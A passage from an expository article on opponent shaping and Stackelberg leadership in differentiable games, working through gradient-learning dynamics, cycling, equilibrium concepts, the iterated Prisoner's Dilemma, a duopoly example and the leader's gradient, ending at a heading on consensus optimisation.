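# Opponent shaping as Stackelberg leadership in differentiable games

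## Games between gradient learners, and how plain gradient descent fails in them

Opponent shaping is a way of training a learning system that shares its environment with other learning systems. Most such systems learn by gradient descent. They compute how a small change in each parameter would affect their loss, a number that measures how badly they are doing, and then move the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. A shaping learner also computes how its own parameters affect the other learners' next step, and adjusts its parameters partly to influence that step. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the best-known method of this kind.

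A shaping learner reasons similarly to the Stackelberg leader, an older idea from game theory. The leader chooses first and expects the other player to respond as well as possible to that choice. How close the resemblance is depends on the game and on how both players learn. The reasons for wanting either are hard to see without first looking at what happens when every player just follows its own gradient.

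### Two players, two losses

Suppose a single loss is smooth, grows without bound in every direction, and has only isolated points where its gradient is zero. Gradient descent with small enough steps then converges to one of those points from any start, as Letcher (2020) recalls in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*.

In a differentiable game, each player has its own parameters and a smooth loss that depends on every player's parameters. A familiar example is the generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Most of the ways plain gradient descent fails can be shown with two players who each control one number. Player 1 controls x and minimises L1(x, y), while player 2 controls y and minimises L2(x, y). Researchers call the other player the "opponent" even when the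 two losses are identical.

Put each player's gradient of its own loss side by side and you get the simultaneous gradient,

ξ = (∂L1/∂x, ∂L2/∂y).

A naive learner follows its own entry of ξ and treats the other player as part of a fixed environment. If both players are naive and use step size η, one round of learning takes (x, y) to (x, y) − ηξ. This looks like gradient descent, but *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that ξ need not be the gradient of any single function. Small enough steps down a single function lower its value every time, so the path can never return to an earlier point. Two players descending different functions have no shared quantity that falls with every step, so their joint path can loop.

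The game Jacobian J shows whether this can happen. It is the matrix of derivatives of ξ:

| | change in x | change in y |
|---|---|---|
| player 1's gradient | ∂²L1/∂x² | ∂²L1/∂x∂y |
| player 2's gradient | ∂²L2/∂y∂x | ∂²L2/∂y² |

The diagonal entries of J are the curvature of each player's loss in its own parameter. The off-diagonal entries measure how much each player's gradient changes when the other player moves. For a single loss, J is the Hessian, which is symmetric. In a game, the two off-diagonal entries come from different losses and can differ, and when they do, ξ is not the gradient of any function. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) point out in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* that two naive learners in such games can reproduce the Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a permanent cycle, and that three can reproduce the chaotic Lorenz system.

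### Spiralling away from the equilibrium

The simplest failure occurs in a game where player 1 chooses x to minimize L1 = xy and player 2 chooses y to minimize L2 = −xy, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The origin is one because each player's loss stays at zero if only that player moves. It is the only one because player 1 can lower its loss without limit by changing x whenever y is nonzero, and player 2 can do the same by changing y whenever x is nonzero.

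Here ξ = (y, −x), and a step of naive learning takes

(x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx).

The new squared distance from the origin is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = x² − 2ηxy + η²y² + y² + 2ηxy + η²x² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The cross terms cancel, so each step multiplies the players' squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η², wherever they start. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by one per cent a step, so the players are about 1.6 times as far from the equilibrium after a hundred steps and about 145 times as far after a thousand.

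Suppose the players start at (1, 0). Player 1's gradient is zero, so it stays put, while player 2 raises y because x is positive. Once y is positive, player 1 lowers x, eventually past zero. Player 2 then lowers y because x is negative, and the players continue around the circle. Each player's step makes sense given the other's previous position, but the other has moved by the time the step takes effect.

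Smaller steps only slow the outward spiral. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players circle at a constant distance from the origin, since x² + y² no longer changes. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, prove that any one of three conditions prevents convergence: the step sizes are constant over time, never negative, or equal for both players. The same holds for every game of the form L1 = xᵀBy, L2 = −L1, where x and y are vectors and B is any nonzero matrix. Letting the players move in turn stops the outward spiral, but they still cycle.

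The players can approach the equilibrium by a strange method, in which they take turns stepping up their own losses. In the first round, player 1 takes a normal step of size h while player 2 takes a step of the same size up its own loss. In the next round they swap roles. After the two rounds (x, y) has become ((1 − h²)x, (1 − h²)y), which is closer to the origin. So the gradients do contain the information needed to reach the equilibrium. But a player who regularly steps up its own loss, in time with the other, is no longer a naive learner in any useful sense, and two self-interested players seem unlikely to agree to such a schedule.

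### Which resting points are worth reaching

Naive learners stop only at fixed points, where ξ = 0. Not all fixed points are desirable, and there are two common criteria for which ones are.

The local Nash equilibrium comes from game theory. It is a point where neither player can lower its own loss by a small change in its own parameter while the other player's parameter stays fixed. Such a point is a fixed point, and the curvature of each player's loss in its own parameter cannot be negative there. The definition does not depend on the off-diagonal entries of J.

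The other comes from optimisation. A stable fixed point is a fixed point where J is invertible and positive semidefinite, meaning that uᵀJu ≥ 0 for every vector u. In the case of two scalar players, write a and d for the diagonal entries of J and b and c for the off-diagonal ones. The condition becomes

a ≥ 0, d ≥ 0, 4ad ≥ (b + c)², and ad ≠ bc.

The interaction between the players matters here. With a single player, this definition selects the ordinary minima that gradient descent can find. A strict saddle is a fixed point where J has an eigenvalue with negative real part, so naive learners move away from it along some direction.

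A stable fixed point is one that a good learning rule ought to reach, but naive learners may not reach it. In the cycling game, a and d are zero while b = 1 and c = −1, so the origin passes the test for stability, yet naive learners spiral away from it. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) requires only that J be semidefinite so that the definition includes this point.

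Neither notion implies the other. Suppose both players have the same loss, L1 = L2 = xy. The origin is a global Nash equilibrium, because a player who moves alone leaves the product at zero. But J has off-diagonal entries 1 and 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1 and the origin is a strict saddle, which is not stable. Both losses fall without limit if the players move simultaneously in opposite directions, along x = −y. Each step of naive learning multiplies x + y by 1 − η and x − y by 1 + η, so the learners eventually move away from the origin unless they start with x exactly equal to y.

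Their escape is an instance of a general result by Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, who show that, under mild conditions and with small enough steps, naive learners converge to strict saddles only from a set of starting points with zero volume. Avoiding strict saddles is desirable in the shared-loss game but may not be in other games. Mazumdar and colleagues studied randomly drawn linear quadratic games, a standard benchmark in which the players steer a linear system at quadratic cost. In many of these games, they found that the global Nash equilibrium was a strict saddle, so gradient learners will almost surely miss it.

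Conversely, a stable fixed point need not be a local Nash equilibrium. In *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) show this by changing the cycling game slightly, to L1 = x³ + xy and L2 = −xy. The cubic term adds nothing to J at the origin, so J is the same there as before and the origin is a stable fixed point. It is not a local Nash equilibrium, because with y = 0 player 1's loss is x³, which player 1 can lower by moving to any small negative x. The paper still defends the stable point, arguing that although player 1 gains at first by moving away, the xy terms dominate near the origin and player 2's reaction later raises player 1's loss. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on how the other player will respond, which the Nash definition deliberately leaves out.

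Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Balduzzi and colleagues originally required the semidefinite condition to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the point, which makes every stable fixed point a local Nash equilibrium. The cubic game's fixed point is not stable under that definition, because the entry 6x in its Jacobian is negative for every negative x. Later work, including both papers led by Letcher, imposes the condition only at the point.

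Naive learners can also settle at points that satisfy neither definition. Mazumdar and colleagues describe a family of games where this happens, such as L1 = x² + 2xy and L2 = −y²/2 − 2xy. At the origin, player 2's loss is at a maximum in y, so any move by player 2 alone would lower it. Yet both eigenvalues of J have real part 1/2, and with η below 1/2 the players converge to the origin. Player 1's responses keep pulling player 2 back, so convergence is weak evidence that either learner is doing well.

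### The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma

The games so far are too small to contain anything like a promise or a threat. The standard test for those is the Prisoner's Dilemma, played over and over. In each round both players choose to cooperate or defect. Turned from rewards into losses, the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues use are these, with player 1's loss first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
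|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does, but two players who both defect lose 2 each, when they would have lost only 1 each by cooperating. Repetition changes the problem because a choice in one round can affect choices in later rounds. A discount factor γ sets how much later rounds count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry notes that γ can equally be read as the probability of another round. Foerster and colleagues set γ = 0.96, which on that reading gives an average game of 25 rounds.

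Each player remembers only the previous round, so its strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) lists them in this order: first round, after both players cooperated, after only the other player defected, after only the player itself defected, and after both defected. Always-defect is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0).

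This is a differentiable game with five parameters per player. The two strategies fix the probabilities p of the four outcomes in the first round, and a four-by-four matrix P of the chances of passing from each outcome to the next. Player 1's average discounted loss per round is then

L1 = (1 − γ) pᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹ℓ,

where I is the identity matrix and ℓ = (1, 3, 0, 2) lists its losses in the four outcomes. The formula is smooth in all ten probabilities, so the players can compute exact gradients. To keep the probabilities between 0 and 1, learners usually adjust unconstrained numbers and pass them through a squashing function.

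Both strategies form Nash equilibria when paired with themselves, tit-for-tat on condition that the future matters enough. The payoffs make it easy to see how much is enough. In every cell of the table, a player's own cooperation costs it exactly 1 and the other's cooperation saves it exactly 2. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability p₁ after one's own cooperation and p₀ after one's own defection. Cooperating now costs 1 and saves 2γ(p₁ − p₀) in the next round, so it pays only if

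p₁ − p₀ > 1/(2γ).

The difference is 1 against tit-for-tat, where cooperating is better than defecting whenever γ is above one half, and 0 against always-defect, where cooperating is never better. These are two of infinitely many equilibria. According to the Stanford entry, a "folk theorem" gives an equilibrium for any fraction of rounds spent in mutual cooperation.

The same inequality suggests that naive learners will learn to defect. At γ = 0.96 the threshold is about 0.52. Two players whose probabilities start near one half barely react to each other, so each can lower its loss by defecting. As both defect more, there is even less reciprocity to reward cooperation. Foerster and colleagues found that naive learners mostly end up defecting.

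Tit-for-tat is also a more fragile goal than its reputation suggests, because learned probabilities come close to 0 and 1 without reaching them. Two players who copy each other with even a small error rate will eventually set off long runs of retaliation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that over a very long game without discounting, they do no better than players who choose at random. With these payoffs, that is an average loss of 1.5. Discounting at 0.96 reduces the damage when errors are rare, because most of the weight falls on early rounds.

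### Two complaints about naive learning

One problem is that learning may never settle, as in the cycling game. No correction can prevent this in every game. Letcher constructs a two-player game whose losses grow without bound in every direction but whose only fixed point is a strict maximum, where each player would do better by moving any small distance away. A learning rule that stops only at fixed points and avoids strict maxima cannot settle in this game, so it must either cycle or diverge to infinite losses. Letcher leaves open whether games of practical interest behave like this. Proposed corrections therefore aim for less, usually convergence from starting points near a stable fixed point.

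Learning can also converge to an outcome that is bad for every player. Two naive learners at mutual defection each lose 2 per round, when they would lose only 1 if both cooperated. Neither learner's gradient points towards cooperation, because a player that cooperates alone loses more. Making convergence more reliable doesn't solve this problem. Cooperation looks worthwhile only if at least one player takes into account that the other will change its strategy in response.

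## The leader's problem and the leader's gradient

In 1934, Heinrich von Stackelberg described competition between firms using a model in which one player allows for the other's reaction. According to Basar and Olsder (1980), *On the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games* (Simaan and Cruz, 1973) helped bring the model into control theory, the engineering study of how to steer systems over time.

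Suppose player 1 is the leader, and player 2, the follower, sees player 1's choice before making its own. Write r(x) for player 2's best response, the y that minimises L2(x, y). Player 1's problem is then to

minimise L1(x, r(x)) over x.

A solution x\*, together with the response r(x\*), is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader takes the other player's response function r as fixed but accounts for how its own choice x can influence the response r(x), whereas each player at a Nash equilibrium takes the other's choice as fixed.

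If the follower has several best responses, the leader must assume which one it will choose. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, have the leader assume the follower will choose the one that is worst for the leader. Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) note in *Stackelberg POMDP* that other work breaks ties in the leader's favour. Neither assumption is needed when the best response is unique.

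### What commitment adds to moving first

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, sets two requirements for leadership. The leader must be unable to go back on its choice, and the follower must see that choice before moving. He illustrates them with a small game, given here in payoffs rather than losses, with player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
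|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 plays down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives player 1 a higher payoff than down, whatever player 2 does. If the players choose at the same time, player 2 expects up and plays left, and each gets 1. If player 1 can commit to down, player 2 does better by playing right, and player 1 gets 2.

Announcing "down" without committing to it would achieve nothing. Once player 2 had chosen right, player 1 would want to switch to up and collect 3. Player 2 can predict this, so it would ignore the announcement and play left. Player 1 gains from leading only because it can no longer switch to up.

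Player 1 can do even better by committing to odds. If it plays up with probability 0.49 and down with probability 0.51, right is still player 2's better reply, and player 1 averages 2.49. Player 1 can get as close as it likes to 2.5 this way. Player 2 must know the odds but not see the result of the draw before choosing, because it would play left if it saw that the draw was up.

Commitments of this kind matter in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a strategy is a list of probabilities. Commitment doesn't help the leader in a single round, because the follower defects regardless. But Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023) point out in *Oracles & Followers* that if the leader commits to tit-for-tat in the repeated game, the follower learns to cooperate. With the losses used earlier and a discount factor of 0.96, both players then lose 1 per round instead of the 2 that naive learners usually incur.

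The leader has to commit to the whole plan, though, because a player who moves first in every round but decides afresh each time has much less power. Basar, Haurie and Ricci (1985) recall an example by Simaan and Cruz in which leading stage by stage does not leave the leader better off.

The leader's advantage is also sensitive to small errors in what the follower sees. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, describes the economist Kyle Bagwell's result that if there is any chance the follower misreads the leader's action, the only equilibrium without randomisation is that of the simultaneous game. The advantage does not vanish altogether, because when misreadings are rare enough there is also an equilibrium with randomisation in which the leader nearly always takes the Stackelberg action.

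### Leading in a market with two firms

Von Stackelberg's own setting, two firms choosing how much to produce, is a differentiable game small enough to solve by hand. The firms make x and y units of the same good at no cost and sell everything at the price 12 − x − y. Their losses are their profits with the sign reversed:

L1 = −x(12 − x − y) and L2 = −y(12 − x − y).

Player 2's best response to x is r(x) = (12 − x)/2, and player 1's best response to y has the same form. x and y are best responses to each other only at the Nash equilibrium, x = y = 4, where the price is 4 and each firm earns 16.

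If player 1 leads, it can substitute r(x) for y. Its profit becomes x(12 − x)/2, which is largest at x = 6. Player 2 then produces 3, the price falls to 3, and the profits are 18 and 9. Player 1 gains from leading because each extra unit it produces makes player 2 cut back by half a unit, so the price falls only half as fast as it would if player 2 kept its output fixed.

| | x | y | Price | Profit of player 1 | Profit of player 2 |
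|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Player 1 leads | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Player 1 leads, then goes back on its choice | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

The last row shows that, with player 2 settled on 3, player 1 would earn more by cutting its output to 4.5. If player 2 expected that, it would produce 3.75, to which player 1's best reply is 4.125, and so on until both were back at 4.

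If the follower has a unique best response to each of the leader's choices, the leader never does worse than at its best Nash equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues cite this textbook result. At any Nash equilibrium, the follower is already playing its best response to the leader's choice, so the leader can commit to its own part of that equilibrium and get the same result, and it may find something better. When there are several Nash equilibria, leadership also determines which one the players reach. In an example from Gerstgrasser and Parkes, two people want to eat together but prefer different restaurants, and whoever commits first gets their favourite.

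Committing first does not always help. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock does badly, because the only Nash equilibrium is to randomise evenly and a commitment to rock cannot reproduce it. In *Leadership Games with Convex Strategy Sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) consider games where the follower may have several equally good responses. They find that leading is advantageous with two players, but only when they compare the whole range of payoffs the leader might get. They also find that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

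The follower has no comparable guarantee. It loses in the duopoly and gains in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and its payoff doesn't change when player 1 commits to down in Conitzer's game. The duopoly outcome is different if both firms try to lead.

### The leader's gradient

Player 1 can rarely write down a formula for r(x). If the follower is a neural network, finding r(x) for a single x means training that network to convergence. But to improve its choice in small steps, player 1 needs only the slope of r at the current point, which it can compute from the second derivatives of L2.

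Write D1 and D2 for derivatives in x and y. Then D2L1 is the effect of y on player 1's loss, D22L2 is the curvature of player 2's loss in its own parameter, and D21L2 is the change in player 2's gradient when x changes. By the chain rule, the total derivative of the leader's loss is

D1L1 + D2L1 · r′(x).

At a best response the follower's own gradient is zero, so D2L2(x, r(x)) = 0. This stays true as x varies, so its derivative in x is zero as well:

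D21L2 + D22L2 · r′(x) = 0, which gives r′(x) = −(D22L2)⁻¹ D21L2.

The implicit function theorem guarantees that r exists and is smooth near the point, provided D22L2 is invertible. Substituting the slope into the total derivative gives the leader's gradient:

D1L1 − D2L1 (D22L2)⁻¹ D21L2.

A naive learner would follow only the first term. The second is easiest to read from right to left. A small move by the leader changes the follower's gradient by D21L2. Dividing by the curvature, D22L2, gives the distance the follower must move to bring its gradient back to zero, and multiplying by D2L1 gives the resulting change in the leader's loss. LOLA's shaping term has the same form, with a step size in place of the inverse curvature. The formula also holds when x and y are vectors and D22L2 is a matrix.

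In the duopoly, D1L1 = 2x + y − 12, D2L1 = x, D22L2 = 2 and D21L2 = 1. The leader's gradient is therefore 3x/2 + y − 12, and the follower's gradient is x + 2y − 12. At the Nash equilibrium (4, 4), the leader's gradient is −2, so player 1 raises its output. Both gradients are zero at (6, 3), the Stackelberg equilibrium.

A naive player 1 would not stay at (6, 3), because D1L1 is 3 there and it would cut its output. The correction term exactly cancels this gradient, so the learning rule serves as player 1's commitment for as long as player 1 follows it. Leading also changes where learning can stop, and (4, 4) is not a fixed point for a leader and a follower.

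A zero gradient alone does not make a point an equilibrium, since it could just as well mark a maximum. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2020), in *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, therefore define a differential Stackelberg equilibrium as a point that meets four conditions:

- The follower's gradient D2L2 is zero.
- The follower's curvature D22L2 is positive, or positive definite if y is a vector.
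- The leader's gradient is zero.
- The second total derivative of the leader's loss, which is the curvature of L1(x, r(x)), is positive or positive definite.

The duopoly meets all four conditions. The follower's curvature is 2 and the curvature of L1(x, r(x)) = x²/2 − 6x is 1, both positive. The conditions guarantee a local Stackelberg equilibrium, where the leader's choice is the best among nearby choices. Some local Stackelberg equilibria don't meet them, but Fiez and colleagues prove that among zero-sum games, where L2 = −L1, only a negligible set has such equilibria.

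### A slow leader and a fast follower

The leader's gradient assumes that the follower has already reached its best response. If it has not, the gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose the duopolists are at x = 4 and y = 7. The formula gives 1, so player 1 cuts its output. If the follower were at its best response, y = 4, the formula would give −2 and player 1 would raise its output.

Fiez and colleagues address this with two-timescale learning. Both players' steps shrink over time, but the leader's shrink faster, so the ratio of the leader's step size to the follower's goes to zero. In their duopoly simulations, the step sizes in round k were 1/k for the leader and 1/k^(2/3) for the follower. Because x barely changes on the follower's timescale, the follower has time to settle, and on the leader's timescale it always appears to be close to r(x).

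The simple duopoly would converge even if both players learned at the same speed. Other games do not. Take

L1 = −x² + 3y²/2 and L2 = xy + y²/2.

The follower's best response is y = −x, which leaves the leader with a loss of x²/2, so the origin is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader's gradient is −2x − 3y and the follower's is x + y. If both players take small steps of equal size, they spiral away from the equilibrium. They converge only if the follower learns more than twice as fast as the leader. The leader's own term, −x², pushes x outwards, and moving outwards raises the leader's loss only once the follower reacts, so a follower that reacts too late cannot stop x from growing.

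A naive learner does not, however, become a leader just because its opponent responds quickly. Suppose player 2 in the duopoly responds perfectly and at once, while player 1 follows only D1L1. With y = (12 − x)/2, player 1's gradient is 3x/2 − 6, which is zero at x = 4, so the players end up at the Nash equilibrium. When x is between 4 and 6, player 1 cuts its output even though raising it would increase its profit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a version of this for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. If a leader's updates ignore how its play affects the followers' adaptation, they can on average move it in a direction that makes it worse off. Gerstgrasser and Parkes had already shown that reinforcement learning against followers who best-respond immediately can diverge.

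Fiez and colleagues simulated a duopoly, an easy case, and their results matched the theory. They set the price at 100 − x − y, gave the firms unit costs of 5 and 2, and added random noise to every gradient. Naive learners converged to the Nash outputs of 30.67 and 33.67. When player 1 led on the slower timescale, the outputs converged to 46 and 26, which raised the leader's profit by more than a tenth and cut the follower's by about two fifths.

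### Where leader and follower settle in zero-sum games

The results are cleanest in zero-sum games. An attractor is a resting point to which players converge if they start close enough. Fiez and colleagues prove that when the leader uses the leader's gradient and the follower uses its own, every attractor in a zero-sum game is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. Their 2020 version adds the converse, that every differential Stackelberg equilibrium is an attractor. Naive learners, by contrast, can settle at points that are not equilibria of any kind.

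The proof turns on a cancellation. Put L2 = −L1 into the leader's gradient and differentiate it in y at a resting point. The result is

D12L1 − D22L1 (D22L1)⁻¹ D12L1 = 0.

Near an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, a small error in the follower's position has no first-order effect on the leader's gradient. The matrix of derivatives that governs the players' motion there, which replaces the game Jacobian J, therefore has a zero off-diagonal block, and its eigenvalues are those of the follower's curvature and the leader's total curvature. These eigenvalues are real, so the players do not rotate around the equilibrium. They converge exactly when both curvatures are positive, even if the follower is not faster than the leader.

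Fiez and colleagues show that the distance to a nearby equilibrium shrinks at a geometric rate when gradients are exact and the steps are fixed and small enough. Their 2019 paper also proves convergence with probability one when gradients are noisy and the steps shrink. This result requires that the follower would reach r(x) if x were held fixed, and that the leader would reach its best choice if the follower always responded perfectly. They also bound the probability that players who have come close to an equilibrium later stray from it.

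Stable Nash equilibria are among these attractors. For two scalar players in a zero-sum game, the leader's total curvature is

D11L1 + (D12L1)²/D22L2.

At a Nash equilibrium with positive curvature for both players, the first term is positive and the second is at least zero, so their sum is positive. The sum can also be positive when D11L1 is negative. At such a point, player 1 could lower its loss by moving if player 2 stood still, but moving raises its loss once player 2 responds. The point is therefore a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues construct a zero-sum game in which naive learners are also attracted to two such points.

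This helps explain one of the odd resting points of naive learning from the previous section, though that game is not zero-sum. With L1 = x² + 2xy and L2 = −y²/2 − 2xy, naive learners converge to the origin even though player 2's loss is at a maximum in y there. If player 2 leads, player 1's best response is x = −y, which gives player 2 a loss of 3y²/2, and this is smallest at the origin. The origin is therefore the Stackelberg equilibrium with player 2 as leader, and the learners reach it although neither is trying to lead. This makes it less arbitrary than it first appeared, though it is still not a Nash equilibrium.

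Fiez and colleagues also trained generative adversarial networks with the generator as leader and the discriminator as follower. In one experiment, the networks learned to reproduce a ring of eight clusters of points. Naive learners cycled and performed poorly until their step sizes had shrunk considerably, while the leader and follower quickly came close to the right distribution. The curvatures suggested that the leader and follower had reached a Stackelberg equilibrium that was not a Nash equilibrium. When the networks learned four clusters in a diamond, both methods worked well and appeared to reach equilibria of this kind.

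They then trained networks with millions of parameters to produce handwritten digits. To keep the inverse from becoming too large, they replaced (D22L2)⁻¹ with (D22L2 + λI)⁻¹, using λ = 5,000. A λ this large probably makes the leader's correction very small. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method is computationally feasible at this size, which was its stated purpose, but weak evidence that leading helped.

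### General-sum games and flat followers

When the two losses do not sum to zero, the corner of the matrix is generally nonzero, so the guarantee no longer holds. Fiez and colleagues warn that in such general-sum games the players can settle at a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium, or may never settle, because the dynamics can have periodic orbits.

The first problem appears if one takes the game that needed a fast follower and reverses every sign except that of xy:

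L1 = x² − 3y²/2 and L2 = xy − y²/2.

Now the follower's curvature is −1, so setting its gradient to zero gives y = x, its worst response. Along that line the leader's loss is −x²/2, which is largest at the origin. Yet if both players learn at the same speed, with small steps, they converge to the origin, where each reaches a maximum. The leader's gradient depends on the follower's curvature, but nothing in it requires that curvature to be positive.

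In this example a faster follower fixes the problem, because the origin repels the players once the follower learns more than twice as fast as the leader. Speed should generally help, because if the follower always played a unique best response, the leader would be descending the single function L1(x, r(x)) and could neither cycle nor be drawn to a maximum. The problem arises when the follower is only somewhat faster. How much faster it must be depends on curvatures that the players do not know in advance, and some followers do not best-respond at any speed.

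Fiez and colleagues prove correspondingly weaker results for general-sum games. The players almost never converge to saddle points. They converge to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium if they start near one, though for fixed steps and exact gradients the proof also assumes that the matrix governing their motion has a positive definite symmetric part. But convergence alone does not show that the players have found such an equilibrium.

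A separate problem is that the formula is undefined when D22L2 is singular, because it uses the inverse of D22L2. The simplest case is the game L1 = xy, L2 = −xy, which is the standard example of the cycling that the method was designed to avoid. The follower's loss is linear in y, so its curvature is zero everywhere and the follower has no best response to any nonzero x. The origin is still a local Stackelberg equilibrium, as Fiez and colleagues point out, because the leader's only safe choice is x = 0, but it is not a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

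Adding the constant λ gets around this. The leader's gradient becomes y + x/λ, and with small enough steps the added x/λ turns the outward spiral into an inward one. Player 1 acts as if player 2 incurred a small penalty for large values of y. However, the leader is now, in general, solving a slightly different problem, so its resting points can shift. Fiez and colleagues regard games like xy as exceptional, which is true in the sense of probability, but nearly flat directions are common in practice. In their experiments, the discriminating network's curvature was often close to singular.

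All of these guarantees are also local. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives a simple reason not to expect global ones. If the loss depends on only one player's parameters, finding a Stackelberg equilibrium means finding the global minimum of an arbitrary function, which gradient descent cannot do in general.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on general-sum games has mostly obtained stronger guarantees by making stronger assumptions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues review several examples. Frankel and colleagues (2025) bound the error after a finite number of steps when followers keep learning while the leader changes its choice. They assume that the followers' game is smooth and "strongly monotone", which gives it a single equilibrium, and that the followers' learning steadily approaches that equilibrium. To guarantee a global Stackelberg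 equilibrium, they also need L1(x, r(x)) to be strongly convex, meaning its curvature stays above some positive number. The duopoly meets these conditions, but games between neural networks generally do not.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026) gives finite-time error bounds for games played over many stages. Earlier guarantees were mostly local or held only in the limit. The method repeatedly updates estimates of each action's long-run value and does not use the leader's gradient.

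*A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm for Computing Local Stackelberg Equilibria* (Zenati, Muir and Youcef-Toumi, 2026) presents an algorithm designed to make true equilibria attract the players and false resting points repel them. Each player takes its usual step plus a correction, found by solving a linear system built from the derivatives of both players' gradients. The correction cancels the players' influence on each other's gradients to first order, so that each gradient shrinks or grows independently. Another term pushes both gradients to zero in a finite number of steps. In 500 trials on nonconvex problems, the algorithm succeeded every time with a median of 26 iterations, compared with 456 for the next-fastest algorithms that also always succeeded.

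Those iterations take more computation, since each one requires derivatives of the leader's gradient and the solution of a linear system with as many unknowns as the two players have parameters combined. The convergence proof also assumes that the leader's gradient increases with x when y is fixed. In the game L1 = −x² + 3y²/2, L2 = xy + y²/2, the leader's gradient is −2x − 3y, which decreases with x, so the proof does not cover the origin even though it is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

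## Corrections that leave the fixed points alone: consensus optimization, symplectic adjustment and LookAhead

A leader in the duopoly does not stop at the Nash equilibrium (4, 4), because its gradient is not zero there. Consensus optimization, symplectic gradient adjustment and LookAhead also correct naive learning, but they keep its fixed points and aim to get the players there without circling. Each multiplies the simultaneous gradient ξ by a matrix built from the game Jacobian J. Since ξ is zero at every fixed point, the product is zero there too.

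### Why some games cycle

Write Jᵀ for J with its rows and columns swapped. Any J splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A:

J = S + A, where S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2.

For two scalar players, J is a 2×2 matrix with b in the upper right and c in the lower left. S has the same diagonal as J, and both of its off-diagonal entries are (b + c)/2. A has zeros on its diagonal, (b − c)/2 in the upper right and −(b − c)/2 in the lower left.

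Balduzzi and colleagues build their analysis on the two extreme cases. In a potential game, A is zero everywhere, and ξ is the gradient of a single function φ, the potential. The duopoly is a potential game with φ = x² + xy + y² − 12x − 12y. Naive learners in such a game descend φ together, so they cannot cycle if their steps are small.

Gradient descent can still diverge in potential games, as it does with the shared loss L1 = L2 = xy. *A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Vater, Foglia and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when each player's own curvature is positive. In its example, L1 = x² + 3xy and L2 = y² + 3xy, and the potential falls without limit along x = −y. This example corrects earlier claims that gradient descent always converges in potential games.

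In a Hamiltonian game S is zero everywhere. The name comes from classical mechanics, where the Hamiltonian is the total energy of a system. Its counterpart here is half the squared length of the simultaneous gradient,

H = ½|ξ|²,

whose gradient in any game is Jᵀξ. When the players follow −ξ in tiny steps, H changes at the rate −ξᵀJᵀξ. This equals −ξᵀSξ, because uᵀAu is zero for every vector u. In a Hamiltonian game the rate is therefore zero and H never changes. This is the conservation law behind the cycling in the game L1 = xy, L2 = −xy, where H = (x² + y²)/2 and the players stay on a circle.

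Conflict between the players is not enough to cause this. The game L1 = x² + y², L2 = −L1 is zero-sum, but it is also a potential game, with φ = x² − y². The game L1 = x(y − 1), L2 = −(x − 2)y is Hamiltonian, but its losses do not sum to zero.

The circle appears in a real but tiny generative adversarial network. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies a case where all the real data sit at zero, the generator outputs one number and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin. The discriminator's slope pushes the generator towards zero, but the slope is steepest when the generator gets there, so it pushes the generator past zero. The two parameters cycle just as x and y do in the game xy. Giving the two networks different learning rates did not stop the cycling.

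Most games mix the two extremes. Near a stable fixed point S pulls the players in, or at least does not push them out, while A turns them around the point. Strong turning forces naive learners to take very small steps. If J has an eigenvalue p + qi with p > 0, the step size must be below 2p/(p² + q²). In the game

L1 = x²/2 + 10xy, L2 = y²/2 − 10xy,

the eigenvalues are 1 ± 10i, so naive learners diverge unless their step size is below about 0.02. Without the xy terms the limit would be 2.

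### Consensus optimization

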